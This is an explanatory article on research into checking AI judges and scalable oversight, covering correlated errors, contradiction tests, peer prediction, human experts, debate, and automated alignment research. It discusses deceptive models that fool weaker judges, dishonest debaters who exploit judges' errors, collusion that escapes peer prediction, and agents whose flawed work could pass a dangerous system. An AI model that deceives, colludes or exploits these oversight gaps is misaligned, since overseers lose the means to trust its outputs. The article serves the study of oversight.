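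Models can all get the same question wrong even when the average correlation between them is low. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions and found 16 that all of them got wrong, far more than the correlation between pairs would suggest. No vote among these models could have produced the right answer to those 16. Anyone checking the answer key should start with them.

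Choosing judges from different model families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If *p* and *q* are the shares of false claims that each accepts:

share that both accept = *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, they would both accept 4% if their errors were independent, 9.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% if the correlation were 0.26. Using one method of reading models' verdicts from their internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from about 0.36 to about 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method. Choosing more accurate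 judges can matter more than choosing diverse ones.

Agreement may still help decide which judges deserve an expert's time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. It found cut-off responses that had distorted the comparison between two versions of the coach, and warnings from one judge that no other judge supported. But the paper acknowledges that judges can agree because they share a bias, and that only experts who grade independently can settle whether the scores are right.

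### What contradictions can prove

If two judges disagree about an answer that is either right or wrong, at least one is wrong. This conclusion requires no assumption about how they err. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, extends the idea to a whole test by checking whether any possible answer key would make all the judges accurate enough, and raising an alarm if none would.

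The paper's example has 25 pairs of responses, and the right verdict on each is A, B or a tie. GPT-4 chose A five times, B ten times and a tie ten times. A panel of researchers chose A four times, B 18 times and a tie three times. Suppose an evaluator requires both judges to be right on more than two-thirds of the true As, of the true Bs and of the true ties.

- GPT-4 chose B only ten times, so there can be at most 14 true Bs.
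- The panel chose A only four times, so there can be at most five true As.
- The panel chose a tie only three times, so there can be at most four true ties.

These limits add up to 23, but there are 25 pairs, so at least one judge must fall short on at least one kind of verdict, whatever the right answers are. The calculation doesn't show which judge.

Corrada-Emmanuel reports a stronger result, that at least one judge must be below 50%, and *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) lowers the figure to 46%. The published counts don't support either figure, because they are compatible with an answer key of six As, 15 Bs and four ties under which both judges get at least two-thirds of each kind right. The method is sound, but in this example it can't prove more than the two-thirds limit.

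An evaluator can include a doubtful answer key as one more judge. If the alarm sounds, either the key or one of the judges is at fault. But no alarm of this kind can detect judges that agree on a wrong answer, because they would all score perfectly against a key that matched their verdicts.

Gorbett and colleagues expose some of these shared mistakes by giving each model two claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must have made a mistake. If two models each accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one.

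Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, they also both accept the true claim, and these contradictions show a shared error rate of at least 6%. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim. If both reject it, their answers are consistent and cannot be told apart from two correct verdicts.

In the experiments, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. The test works worst on models trained to answer such pairs consistently, because they rarely contradict themselves even when wrong. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find shared errors from the models' internal activity. Its AUC was 0.82 on the kinds of claims it was trained on but only about 0.65 on new kinds, and the training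 needed labels.

### Peer prediction

Economists have long looked for ways to reward honest answers that nobody can check. Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps predict what other people will say. The idea is that an answer from someone who knows the truth and says it helps predict the answers of others who also know something.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. One model answers a question. A second, often much smaller model, called the expert, estimates how likely a third model is to give the answer it actually gave, first without seeing the first model's answer and then after seeing it:

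score = log(probability after seeing the answer) − log(probability before)

With natural logarithms, the first answer scores 0.92 if it raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, and −0.69 if it lowers the estimate from 20% to 10%. The program repeats this for every pair of models and adds up the scores.

Qiu and colleagues restate a theorem that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to gain by lying if all the others answer honestly. The original proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues also prove a weaker version for large and varied groups whose beliefs differ. Neither result covers models that collude.

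In a training test of the method, a model with 8 billion parameters was first taught to give deceptive answers. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores then restored most of the accuracy it had lost, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Results were worse when a judge model of that size, or even one with 7 billion parameters, chose the preferred answers. A separate test measured how well scores distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. In that test, ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

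The evidence that the method measures correctness in general is weaker. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical subjects, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. Larger experts could also do worse. The correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on tasks with known answers and choosing the best, which requires some trusted labels.

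When half or more of the models in one test were deceptive, the method rewarded deception, although it worked better with a smaller expert. The method can also reward honest mistakes, because its formula doesn't use the true answer. If all the models have learned the same error, a model that honestly states it can score well because its answer helps predict the others'.

### When people are the last reference

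Evaluators who can't trust a record or a model usually turn to human experts, but experts can be less accurate than the systems they check. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects long solutions to difficult problems, some correct and some flawed, and compares how well people and models tell them apart.

In the clearest case, researchers gave doctors an older GPT-4 model's reasoning on medical exam questions, choosing mostly questions the model had answered wrongly. The doctors spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. Of the model's solutions to the 222 questions with the most reliable answers, 160 were flawed.

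| | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single doctor | 92% | 44% | 58% |
| o3-mini, an OpenAI model | 100% | 78% | 84% |

The doctors accepted more than half of the flawed solutions. Rejecting every solution would have been right 72% of the time. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the doctors, because most had trained in Britain and the exam was American. The models may also have seen these public questions in training. Three or more doctors voting might have done better.

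In Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar, a human expert was right about 92% of the time and every model did significantly worse. In programming, the best model was close behind the experts. The models date from early 2025, so newer ones probably do better.

### Debate and decomposition

Debate and decomposition are both meant to get reliable verdicts from a person who couldn't judge the whole answer alone. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers. The argument for a wrong answer should contain a false step, which the other model can point out, so the judge has to assess only that step. Debate should work if lies are harder to defend than to refute.

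Decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones that people or models can answer, then combines their answers to resolve the original question. An evaluator who can't tell whether a long proof is right may be able to tell whether each line follows from the one before.

Both methods assume that the judge can answer the small questions correctly. If a judge assesses each step of a 100-step proof correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, the chance of assessing every step correctly is about 37%. In a debate the judge assesses far fewer steps, but a dishonest debater can choose which step to attack, and can defeat a correct proof by finding one that the judge would wrongly reject.

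Recchia and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, judges who watched a debate were more accurate than judges who heard from a single model randomly assigned to argue for a right or wrong answer. Many of these experiments used questions about a story that the debaters could quote and the judge couldn't read in full. Questions that depend on expertise may be harder to debate. A model might recognise the right answer from thousands of small patterns that it can't explain. Training could then encourage it to defend an answer that is easier to argue for.

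### Random and systematic human error

Asking several people the same question can remove random mistakes. If each person is right 80% of the time and errs independently, the majority of five people is right 94% of the time, and the majority of nine 98%.

But an accuracy of 80% can also mean that everyone gets the same fifth of the questions wrong. A majority of nine people is then right only 80% of the time, and adding more people doesn't help. Shared errors are more dangerous in a debate, because a model trained to win can learn which questions people get wrong.

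Hilton and Irving (2025) examine this weakness in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Irving co-proposed debate in 2018. The theory of debate starts from an imagined procedure that would put an enormous number of questions to people and combine their answers. The procedure is too large to run in full, so the debate serves as a shortcut to its result. The argument for safety is therefore that the full procedure would give a safe answer and that the debate would give the same one.

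Human error can undermine the first part. Hilton and Irving describe a person's answer as a draw from a range of possible answers, so the procedure can correct for random variation by asking enough times. Asking again does not help if the person's usual answer is wrong, and even a perfect debate would then reproduce the wrong result.

Hilton and Irving look for ways to make debate tolerate some systematic errors, provided there are not too many in unknown places. Researchers can plan around only the errors they know about. For example, if they know that people misjudge a certain kind of statistical argument, they can keep such arguments away from the judge or train the judge to handle them. Hilton and Irving present their approach as only a partial remedy.

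### Questions that stay hard after splitting

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which Irving co-wrote, considers AI agents doing the research that establishes whether the next, more capable AI system is safe. Systematic errors could be especially harmful in this case. Even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone, their work could convince people that a dangerous system is safe.

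The paper focuses on tasks with no clear standard of success, where human judgement is also systematically flawed. For example, a researcher may have to decide how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one. Splitting a safety assessment into parts produces many such questions, and experts may disagree about each one. Bowkis and colleagues still consider splitting useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often they are.

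Training agents on human approval can make the remaining mistakes harder to find. Reviewers reject the mistakes they notice, so those that survive tend to be ones people overlook. Agents may also make kinds of mistakes that human researchers rarely make and that reviewers don't think to look for.

A reviewer could check each study, find nothing wrong, and still be far too confident in the overall conclusion, because the studies may all rely on the same false assumption about how AI systems behave. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of passing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten pass it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a false assumption that would make all ten pass it, the chance is at least one in 20.

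A safety assessment has to combine probabilities whose errors depend on one another, sometimes in ways that don't show up when a reviewer compares studies two at a time. Debate and similar methods have no good way to do this, according to Bowkis and colleagues. These methods usually combine parts by simple logic, so that a conclusion holds if every step holds.

One possible remedy is to map the shared assumptions, as some engineers do when they argue that a system is safe, but this covers only the connections that somebody has noticed. Reviewers could also base their assessment on a few key studies, which are easier to compare. If an AI agent picks those studies, however, the reviewers have to trust its choice.

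Another proposal is to have an agent run a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. Developers would score the new studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original research. People could then examine the new studies closely. But if the original studies share a mistaken assumption, new ones that predict their conclusions well may repeat it.

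Bowkis and colleagues also suggest training agents on easier tasks and relying on them to do equally well on harder ones. Checking whether this has worked requires someone to evaluate the harder tasks, which is the original difficulty. Researchers can test an oversight method on problems that experts can judge but the participants can't, or on finished research that the models haven't seen. These tests can measure how well the method protects against the mistakes of non-experts, but not how well it protects against mistakes that experts make too.
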